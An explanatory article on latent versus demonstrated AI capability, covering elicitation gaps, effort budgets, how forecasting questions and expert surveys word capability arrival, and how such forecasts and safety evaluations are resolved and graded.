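# Latent and demonstrated capability in AI forecasts and safety evaluations

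## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do something nobody has seen it do?

A latent capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is something the system could do under stated conditions but that nobody has publicly shown it doing. In July 2026, for instance, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, took a friend's suggestion and set the company's language model Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that dates in its current form from 1939. The model found a counterexample, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts. By then the model had been open to the general public for "a few weeks", according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

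The AI model that refuted the Jacobian conjecture existed for a few weeks before anyone saw it do so. It is defensible to say that AI could refute the conjecture during those weeks, because the model already existed, or that it could not, because nobody had seen it happen. People who score predictions about AI and people who judge whether an AI system is dangerous have to answer questions like this as part of their work.

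A capability is demonstrated, rather than latent, when people have observed it and others can examine the evidence. The capability behind the Jacobian result went from latent to demonstrated very quickly. The counterexample is short enough to fit in a social media post, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which gives a computer-checked confirmation, is dated the day of the announcement. Other capabilities stay latent for much longer, for different reasons.

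### Unattempted, unelicited and undisclosed

A capability is *unattempted* when nobody has run the test or tried the task. The Jacobian counterexample was probably unattempted until July, although other users may have asked the model about it, failed to get an answer and not reported it. Somebody has to think of asking, and a limited number of people do. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that machines are "abysmal" at posing good questions. A problem's reputation also puts people off. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that experts spend less time on a problem once it counts as hard, so some "hard" problems may have had easy solutions all along.

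Evidence that a capability existed before anyone tried to use it usually comes afterwards and needs careful interpretation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Days later, Anthropic staff reported that their own model, Claude Mythos, could disprove it too. One of them, Sholto Douglas, called this a sign of "serious overhang" in a post quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. He may have been right, but the staff who chose the problem already knew that a model had solved it, which was a large hint about where to spend effort. Their success is therefore weaker evidence of what they would have found if they had tried in April, before the announcement.

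A capability is *unelicited* when someone has tested for it, but with too little effort or the wrong method. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: better prompts, tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and software that lets a model work in steps or lets several copies criticise each other. The difference between a model's recorded test performance and its performance with better elicitation is called the elicitation gap, and it can be large.

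*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives examples from mathematics. On an algebra problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro working alone produced a wrong proof, while the related GPT-5.5, inside a program that alternates between writing a proof and checking it, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry even with an expert guiding it, then found one in 20 hours, without expert guidance, inside a more elaborate system. Because Liu helped build these systems and selected the cases, the examples show that gaps between demonstrated and latent capability exist, but not how common they are.

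A capability is *undisclosed* when the public does not know about a result, or a whole system, that the developer has. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that in recent months, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The public now knows that the capability exists but cannot examine the evidence.

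When an AI system has not publicly demonstrated a capability, outside observers cannot tell why. By October 2026, for example, no AI system had publicly broken any important cryptography, but an observer could not have told whether the models were unable to do it, nobody had tried properly, or somebody had succeeded and said nothing.

### Four dates for one achievement

A capability becomes publicly known in four steps: it comes to exist, someone tries to use it, someone succeeds, and the public learns of the success. For the Jacobian counterexample, the last three steps happened within about a day of each other, as far as anyone has said. They can also happen far apart. In an invented example, the task is to write a working compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) for a new programming language, given only the language's specification.

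| Month | What happens | Status of the capability from then on |
|---|---|---|
| January | A laboratory finishes training a model that could do the task with the right tools and two days of running time | Unattempted |
| March | One team pastes in the specification, asks once, and gets broken code | Unelicited |
| June | Another team supplies the tools and the two days, gets a working compiler, and tells nobody | Undisclosed |
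| October | The second team publishes the compiler and the records of the run | Demonstrated |

AI achieved this in January if the capability only had to exist, in June if someone had to succeed in using it, and in October if there had to be public evidence. At the end of August, it would have been right to say that AI had done it on the first two readings, but wrong on the third. The first attempt, in March, doesn't mark an achievement on any of these readings, but it does affect what people believe. If the first team talked about its attempt, the only result in circulation until October was a failure.

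January is the least certain of these dates because it rests on a claim about what would have happened if someone had taken the right approach, not on an event that anybody saw.

### The "if" inside "can"

Philosophers have long analysed "can" as a hidden conditional, and Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the idea to AI. Roughly, a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". In their full definition, there must be some set of background conditions (the prompt, the procedure for choosing each next word and any surrounding software) under which the model reliably succeeds at X, across many instances of the task, when its output is best explained as being directed at X.

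Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for "trying" that does not require the model to have a mind. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. If the user had first told the model to print 57 whatever the question, its answer to 23 + 34 would still be correct, but it would also print 57 for 24 + 34, so the correct answer would be no evidence that it can add.

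Background conditions matter because they may cause a failure even when the ability is present. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he makes mistakes, but he has not lost the ability. Like the bad lighting, the March team's single request in the compiler story was a poor condition for showing an ability.

Requiring reliability excludes lucky successes, but it doesn't quite suit discoveries, because a conjecture needs to be refuted only once. Alpöge's result establishes that an AI system found a counterexample to this conjecture, but it provides much less evidence about whether the same model could regularly refute conjectures of similar difficulty. A forecasting question may concern only the single event, while a safety test is usually meant to measure the repeatable ability.

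In practice, a person also has to try, by choosing the task, writing the prompt and paying for the computing time. On an account that includes this person, a system can do X if it would succeed when someone tried to get it to do X under stated conditions.

A well-known objection to accounts of this kind, which goes back to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer, is that "she would succeed if she tried" can be true of someone who is unable to try. Harding and Sharadin raise the AI version against their own account. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to stop them producing things like hate speech. If this training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would produce it if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability.

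Harding and Sharadin are not sure that the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case. They mention a possible repair, which requires that some action be practically available to the model (that it have a real probability of producing the text in question) and that attempting this action would typically bring X about. They also point out that real training of this kind is easy to undo with a little further training. Anyone with access to the model's internal parameters may therefore find the "lost" ability easy to recover. Whether the model "can" do it then depends on whether retraining is allowed as part of trying.

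### The effort budget

Whether an AI system can do something has no definite answer until someone specifies an effort budget, meaning who tries, for how long, with which tools, and with or without retraining the model. If the budget is zero, the system can do only what people have already seen it do. An unlimited budget makes "can" meaningless, since even a program that typed random symbols into a proof checker would eventually find every proof there is.

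In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) builds a formal theory on this point, describing a system by the performance it reaches at each budget of computational work. He calls success at a low budget "grasp" and success that takes an enormous amount of work "grind". His example of a very large budget is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (a version with an added external force). Roughly 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model working through software, ran for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent running without a break. A person using the same model in a chat window for an afternoon cannot do what that system did.

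Sometimes a budget is written down. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* is the full instruction that led its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to settle a problem about networks that had been open for some fifty years. It allows up to 64 agents at once, bars the model from searching the web for a solution, and requires at least eight hours of work before the model considers giving up. Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the text is there to make the model put in the effort. The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so the model used much less time than the prompt allowed.

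The prompt also instructs the model to assume that a complete proof exists. This information narrows the search, since someone who did not know whether the conjecture was true would have had to divide their effort between proving and refuting it. Sunehag holds outside information fixed when comparing systems because a hint reduces the work that remains.

A capability claim also has to make clear what "the system" is. In Liu's examples, one could say either that the model had the ability all along and the surrounding software brought it out, or that only the combination has it. Harding and Sharadin lean towards the second description once the software becomes complex enough. They also count a retrained model as a new model, though they accept that if very little retraining brings out an ability, this is evidence that the original had it. Either convention works if people state which one they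 are using. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation conditions as only a claim about a test configuration.

So the January date in the compiler story is correct if we allow two days and the right tools, provided those tools existed in January. If we allow only one unaided request, every date in the table is wrong.

### Scoring people and guiding precautions

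Forecasters face this issue when a question is resolved, meaning that someone decides how it turned out under criteria stated in advance. Under a *feasibility rule*, a capability counts once someone could achieve it within a set amount of effort. Some expert surveys ask about AI in these terms. Under a *demonstration rule*, a capability counts only once someone has shown it publicly.

The choice feeds directly into the forecaster's score. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no; lower is better. Take a forecaster who gave 70% to an AI-written compiler by the end of August:

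feasibility rule (yes): (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; demonstration rule (no): (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Nothing about the model or the forecast differs between the two results.

Safety testers face the forecaster's choice between feasibility and demonstration before a model's release. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If a model tests below a threshold, the developer has to decide whether to count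 an ability that better elicitation might have revealed.

Forecasts and safety evaluations serve different purposes, though. A forecasting score rates forecasters, and it is fair only if strangers can agree on the outcome from evidence they can all see. This favours resolving questions on demonstrated capability, even though a forecaster who was right about the technology will sometimes be marked down. Resolving them on latent capability can be hard, as the cryptography findings show. Because the discovery dates were withheld, no outsider can tell whether a question about AI finding such a weakness by, say, 1 October should resolve yes.

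Safety evaluations inform decisions about precautions, and the first public demonstration of a dangerous ability may be the harm itself. This is a reason to count what a model could do, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. But a developer who counts every conceivable ability will withhold useful systems because of abilities that no realistic attacker could elicit.

Safety testers can base their elicitation effort on what an attacker could do. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to study what malicious actors with different skills and computing resources could draw out of a model. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise ties elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers the developer has in mind, although the reviewers wanted to know what resources it assumes. A forecasting question has no attacker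 to use as a reference, so whoever writes the question has to choose how much elicitation effort to assume.

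## How do forecasting questions word the arrival of a capability?

Writers of forecasting questions usually choose between latent and demonstrated capability in a few words, without stating a rule. They ask when an AI "could" do a task, when the task will be "feasible", when someone will have "achieved" it, or when a developer will have "announced" it. Each wording can give the same capability a different arrival date.

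### From "could" to "publicly announced"

One question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability forecasts, asks when an AI system will exist that "could (if it chose to!)" carry out a request to build a programming system that can itself write speech transcription software from scratch. Nobody has to make the request, and the condition sets no limit on time or money. Some commenters have argued that AI already meets it. Public datasets and standard training scripts make the transcription step easy, so the answer depends largely on whether "from scratch" means a new design or only newly written code.

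The best-known surveys of AI researchers define "feasible" more carefully. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, such as translating languages and writing a bestselling book. Respondents were told to count a task as feasible if a lab with as many resources as any in the field could get an AI to do it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which recruited 2,778 researchers and included 39 tasks, 32 of them from the 2016 survey with only minor edits.

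This definition includes an effort budget of just under a year at a leading lab. It also puts the arrival of a capability earlier than "could" does, because the system doesn't have to exist yet. Suppose the lab in the compiler story spent eight months building the model that it finished in January. The task was then feasible by the previous May at the latest, and earlier if the lab could have started sooner.

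Respondents may not consider only feasibility, even when told to. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave the same chance by 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning that "machines could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply. The two events look nearly the same, and both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are about 70 years apart. One possibility they suggest is that some people thought the question about occupations required employers to adopt the machines. The questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If the adoption explanation is even partly right, a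 forecast labelled "feasible" is partly a forecast of what businesses will do.

Zhang and her co-authors used the wording "achieved and made public" in a 2019 survey of AI researchers. Under this wording, a capability must be demonstrated, and a success kept secret does not count.

Another question that Metaculus hosts, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, can resolve without a demonstration, despite the word "tested" in its title. Its criteria, reproduced on the play-money prediction market Manifold, require a single system to be able to pass a two-hour Turing test (persuading expert questioners that it is human), assemble a complicated model car, and do well on sets of exam and programming problems. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system is able to meet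 the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. In every case, the date is the day when the system and its capabilities were first publicly described.

Accepting the developers' statement makes sense for a test like the model car, which a company might never run. It also lets the question resolve on a capability that nobody has demonstrated, provided the developers claim it publicly. A question that Metaculus opened earlier, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), has the same phrase in its title and has drawn more than 1,600 forecasters.

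In the compiler story, where the model existed from January and the public learned of its success in October, the four wordings give these dates:

| Wording | What has to be true | When the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "could (if it chose to!)" | A system exists that would succeed if it tried | January |
| "feasible" | A leading lab could build such a system in under a year | Before January |
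| "achieved and made public" | Someone has done it and told the public | October |
| "devised, tested, and publicly announced" | A public demonstration, a credible claim by the developer, or a panel's vote | October, or as early as January if the laboratory had announced then that its model could do it |

### What the 2016 and 2019 surveys can show together

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to comparing forecasts made under "feasible" with forecasts made under "achieved and made public", which might show how long capabilities stay latent. The researchers wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 responded and 296 gave usable forecasts, most of them in September and October 2019. Part of the sample answered a corrected version in March 2020 because a technical fault had left some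 questions out. Each person forecast three milestones from a set that included 18 from the 2016 survey.

Zhang and colleagues dropped the word "feasible" to make it easier to judge objectively whether a forecast had come true. They expected the new wording to be harder to satisfy, since a milestone is achieved only if it is feasible and somebody chooses to pursue it. Even so, the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of the 18 milestones. The date by which respondents gave an AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. The equivalent date moved 29.3 years earlier for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 11.9 years earlier for routinely proving publishable theorems.

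The argument that beliefs must have changed runs as follows. Nobody can achieve a milestone before it is feasible, so a consistent forecaster never gives an earlier date for public achievement than for feasibility. If the achievement date in 2019 is earlier than the feasibility date in 2016, then:

feasible (2019 view) ≤ achieved and public (2019 view) < feasible (2016 view).

The 2019 respondents must therefore have expected feasibility sooner than the 2016 respondents did, although no one asked them about it. When the date moved later, we can't infer whether expectations about feasibility changed. For example, the date for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds moved from mid-2020 to late 2022. The 2019 respondents may have been more pessimistic about the technology, or they may have expected the same progress and allowed two years for someone to use it for this task.

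The surveys differed in more than their wording, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that an earlier date makes it "certain" that beliefs have changed. Different people answered, with an average of only 36.5 forecasts per milestone. Of two statistical tests for a change in the milestone forecasts as a whole, one found a difference significant at the 1% level and the other found none. Some descriptions had also changed. The 2016 survey asked about high-school essays, while the 2019 survey asked about a ten-page essay for a college history class, which is presumably harder.

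The format of the questions may matter more. In both surveys, some people gave probabilities for fixed dates and others gave dates for fixed probabilities. The fixed dates were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in the 2016 survey and 1, 5 and 10 years ahead in the 2019 survey. Seeing nearer dates could have led people to give earlier answers, whatever they believed about AI. Format had a large effect in 2016. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years, depending on the format.

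Zhang and colleagues also went back to people who had taken the 2016 survey, and 41 of them forecast milestones again. Their forecasts did not differ significantly overall between the two years, but those who saw the fixed-probability format, which had not changed, gave longer timelines in 2019 (p = 0.041). This could happen if they had kept their views about the technology and allowed some time between feasibility and a public result, but it could also happen if they had become more pessimistic, and the group is small.

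Shifts of two or three decades are decent evidence that researchers had become more optimistic about some milestones, since the change in wording alone should have made their forecasts later. But the comparison can't show how long researchers expected capabilities to stay latent. To measure that, a survey would have to ask a random half of its respondents when a milestone will be "feasible" and the other half when it will be "achieved and made public", just as these surveys split respondents between the two question formats.

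In a supplement to their 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent language models might already be able to meet some of the milestones: writing the history essay, answering easily searchable factual questions better than a person, and reading a passage aloud like a voice actor. As far as they knew, nobody had tested recent models on these milestones, so the capabilities were at most latent.

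The Angry Birds milestone was less clear. It required an AI to beat the best human players in an annual competition, and none had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have been feasible but that no large organisation had put in the effort, since academic labs with less computing power had won the competition in most years. The competition's organisers suspected that it was not yet feasible, because deep learning did not suit the task. The competition results fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the 2016 forecast of feasibility by mid-2020 was too early.

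### A question that could resolve to one person's opinion

Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, wrote a question about latent capability that would resolve even if nobody demonstrated the capability. The question, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, was whether an AI system would beat the combined forecast of Metaculus' users before 2026. A demonstration would settle it. If there was neither a demonstration nor a negative result in the last quarter of 2025, the question was to resolve to the probability Pfau personally gave that an existing system could do it. A resolution of 60% would pay traders who had bet on yes 60% of what a full yes would have paid.

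Pfau's credence was about whether four months of one engineer's time would be enough to fine-tune a pre-2026 AI (train it a little further) and add the supporting software it needed to beat the Metaculus community. The measure was the mean Brier score over all yes-or-no questions on the site.

Pfau proposed the four-month budget in the comments after people had placed bets, and offered to add it if nobody objected within a week. Noa Nabeshima, a trader, had asked whether fine-tuning counted, and Pfau replied that a limited amount did. Another trader questioned Pfau's suggestion that the AI should outperform "on average for at least 50% of the questions", since the comparison would simply be between two averages. Pfau agreed that the original wording implied all questions, and admitted to not having said which types of question.

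One trader who bet "no" thought that AI could do it in principle, but that "it's just not clear it will be done in practice". That would be a good reason to bet "no" if the question required a demonstration, but it was a weaker one under Pfau's terms, because if nobody tried, the outcome would depend on what was possible in principle.

Pfau had promised not to trade, which removed an obvious conflict of interest, but traders still had to predict Pfau's opinion as well as the technology. Roughly, a fair price for the market was

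P(AI shown to win) + P(no result either way) × Pfau's expected credence.

On 16 December 2025, a little over two weeks before the market closed, the price was 51%, compared with 60% in April and 47% in October, according to Manifold. Many different beliefs would produce that price. Suppose traders expected Pfau's credence to be 60%. If they gave a 15% chance to a demonstrated win and a 60% chance to no result, the price would be 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.51. If they gave a 45% chance to a win and a 10% chance to no result, it would be 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.51. Outsiders therefore could not infer from the price alone whether traders expected a demonstrated win, or no result and a high credence from Pfau.

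Two later findings don't settle whether Pfau's proposition was true, because neither measures what one engineer could have done in four months with a model from 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 general-purpose models were approaching the Metaculus community's accuracy, though its comparison left out software built specially for forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test.

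A similar Manifold market, *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log loss*, avoids this problem by using a demonstration rule. It also compares AI with the Metaculus community, using log loss, another measure of forecasting error. One trader gave the example of an AI built in 2030 that uses only data from before 2024 and beats the human forecasts made in 2024. On that trader's reading, the result would count for 2030 but not for any earlier year.

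### The case for each wording

People who ask when a task will become feasible want to know about the technology, apart from the decisions of the few organisations that could use it. Grace described the survey's tasks as ones that would be "open to automation". Someone planning for lost jobs or new risks may care more about when a task becomes feasible than about when AI first does it publicly, which depends partly on who found the task worth the money. If no large lab cares about Angry Birds, a forecast of when AI will publicly win at it depends largely on whether a lab will take an interest.

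Feasibility is a matter of opinion even when the question is about the present. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and the median respondent thought that 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do could "be feasibly automated now". There was no list of automated tasks to check this against. The same difficulty comes up when people grade old forecasts. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* planned to count human-level speech transcription as not yet reached, but allowed that top labs might achieve it with a year of work.

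One remedy is to appoint a panel of judges. *Long list of AI questions* proposes a forecasting question that a "resolution council" would settle with its best estimate. The result would depend less on one person's views than it did in Pfau's market, but forecasters would still be predicting the panel's opinions.

Anyone can check a public demonstration, but its date depends on disclosure as well as on the technology. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that if AI companies do not quickly release their most powerful systems, their employees may be able to judge a forecast about automation before the public can.

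A question that requires a capability to be demonstrated also needs to state how much effort may go into the demonstration, and question writers often leave this out. According to Pfau, most questions about AI benchmarks don't say whether the model may search the web, or answer many times and submit the most common answer. Pfau guesses that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, are ambiguous enough to move a forecast by more than ten percentage points.

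## What happens to a forecast when nobody runs the test?

Under a demonstration rule, a forecast that AI will be able to do something is partly a forecast that somebody will test it. If nobody does, the forecast counts as wrong or the question stays open, even if AI can do it. Forecasts made under a feasibility rule have a related problem, because the people who grade them years later usually have only public demonstrations as evidence.

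### The survey milestones, graded in 2023

In the 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when each of 32 tasks would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it with at most a year's work. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded their answers by working out when AI first did each task. He calls this "hard and subjective", and one of his tables dates human-level speech transcription to 2022 and the reconstruction of a 3D scene from a video to 2021, while the others list both as not yet done.

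Katja Grace, who ran the 2016 survey, repeated it in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, so it included some tasks that AI had already done. These are some of the results:

| Task | First done, according to Alexander | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
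| Group previously unknown objects into classes | 2021 | Mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | Mid-2026 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Beat the best human Angry Birds players | Not by 2023 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Prove new theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals | Not by 2023 | 2066 | 2037 |

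The strangest forecast is the one for poker, a milestone that the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach in 2027. The program Pluribus had already won at Texas hold 'em in 2019 against opponents who included a World Series of Poker champion. All three judges who assessed the milestones agreed that this win was enough to meet the poker milestone.

Pluribus's win was public, so this capability was demonstrated rather than latent. Some respondents may not have heard of it, and others may have read the milestone more strictly, for example as requiring a win in a real tournament. Alexander also considers that people may have assumed a survey wouldn't ask about things AI had already done, and so concluded they had misunderstood the question.

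Alexander checks this against ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended. The judges credited it with five more milestones. AI had not publicly reached any of the five when people answered, and the median forecasts put them between four and ten years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. In the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's forecast date moved three years later. If a milestone is reached in 2023, someone who always answers "about six years" will have been off by about one year in 2016 and about five years in 2022.

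Alexander treats "three months" as the right answer for ChatGPT's five milestones, but under the survey's definition they were already "feasible", because a lab would reach them well within a year. Some of these capabilities may also have been latent in existing systems, as Zhang and colleagues suggested for the easily searchable factual questions.

Alexander grades forecasts of feasibility by the dates of public achievements. This makes the 2016 respondents look slightly too optimistic, since each task became feasible some time before anyone did it. For example, AI started answering searchable questions better than an expert in late 2022, about a year later than the respondents predicted. If we allow a lab a year to do the task, as the survey did, the task was feasible by late 2021 and the forecast was about right. With the same correction, their 2023 forecast for high-school history essays,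 which Alexander praises as exactly right, was a little too pessimistic.

No such correction is possible for tasks that nobody has done. By the end of 2022, the dates forecast in 2016 had passed for five tasks that Alexander marks as not achieved: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of training. He gives the same mark to tasks that strong teams failed at and tasks that no strong team attempted. For instance, a lab has little reason to attempt another of the survey's milestones, training a Go program on only as many games as a human champion has played (about 50,000), because the limit would handicap its program.

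Alexander counts Angry Birds as the only milestone outside the 2016 respondents' 90% confidence interval. In 2022, respondents again expected AI to do this task soonest. But it is a poor test of their judgment about feasibility. If Zhang and colleagues are right that no large organisation had seriously tried by 2022, we don't know what a leading lab could have done in a year. The forecast may still have been wrong, as the competition's organisers suspected.

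In mathematics, by contrast, AI systems met the theorem milestone, as Alexander words it, in 2026 with results such as the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. That was 40 years earlier than the 2016 respondents predicted and 11 years earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted. AI companies have spent heavily on famous mathematical problems, while the Angry Birds competition has depended mostly on university groups.

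This may partly explain why the 2022 respondents so poorly predicted the order in which AI would do the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the forecast order and the actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2. The respondents were asked about difficulty, but the actual order also depended on what companies wanted to build. This can't be the whole explanation, because the respondents also misjudged the tasks that ChatGPT was about to do.

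### A question that needs four tests and one system

Metaculus' question about "weakly general AI", which opened in January 2020, requires somebody to run four tests. The question's text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. An AI system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell programs from people by conversation;
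- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

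One "unified" system has to do all of this, a requirement meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. The question resolves under the same rules as Metaculus' harder question about general AI, so a credible statement from the developers can be accepted in place of a demonstration.

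In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the Winograd test to GPT-3, the SAT to GPT-4 and a weak Turing test to GPT-4.5, which left only the Atari game. Because these are three different models, no single system had yet been shown to meet even three criteria on the question's terms. The newest of the three could probably have done what the older two did, but this is an inference about latent capability, and the question requires a demonstration or a statement by the developers.

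Some tests also went unrun when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, an association of researchers who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), compared the model with a long list of proposed tests. For Turing's imitation game, its table lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. The Society notes that several of the proposed kinds of test had not been tried directly on Astra, and that abilities shown across several systems have not necessarily all been shown by any one of them.

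A statement from OpenAI could in principle settle the Metaculus question without a public test. On the day of the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The AGI Society points out that he did not specify a definition or a test. The Metaculus rule requires the developers to say that their system meets these four criteria, and Brockman's remark did not mention any of them, including Montezuma's Revenge.

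The Turing test has become harder to run because the Loebner Prize has ended. The question asks only for a test "of the type" that would win the silver medal, so another contest would do, but somebody has to organise it and persuade others that it is equivalent. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one, with judges trying to catch the machine out.

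In September 2021, Metaculus opened a separate question on when the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal to an AI. The median forecast among five people was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, with a resolution date of 27 October 2021. That resolution gave forecasters no evidence about whether a machine would be able to win the medal by 2031.

People betting on these criteria have noticed the problem. A market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve according to whether its creator felt, in hindsight, that the criteria had been met. One trader asked what would happen if nobody tried the Loebner test. In a 2022 comment that Alexander quotes, TemetNosce, a highly ranked Metaculus forecaster, was less worried about whether an AI could pass than about "whether any given AI will do all these tests or get said statement".

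Metaculus' question was still open in the second half of 2026, when about 1,800 people had made forecasts and the median date was 3 September 2027. The median has moved little as the models have improved, from 17 October 2027 in late October 2025 to 23 June 2028 around the middle of 2026 and then back to 2027. Forecasters may doubt that a single system could pass all four tests, or they may think one could but doubt that anyone will bother to show it. Readers can't tell which from the median date alone, just as they can't from the price in Pfau's market.

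The game may be a real obstacle. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist tried out OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a computer through the screen, partly because of this question, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships. Astra is much better. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had it play the full 3D puzzle game Portal without a walkthrough, and it finished in 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours*. This makes it more likely that Astra could explore 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours, but that old Atari game places different demands on timing.

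The SAT criterion is hard to verify because outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in a commercial model's training data. Data drawn from a large part of the web may well include more than nine, so a model could fail this condition even if it were far better at mathematics than the question requires.

### A virology test that arrived late

For the Virology Capabilities Test, the delay was in building the test. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, wanted to know whether language models could help with problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment had failed. Many existing benchmarks asked for textbook facts, but virologists learn much of what they need in practice from colleagues rather than from textbooks.

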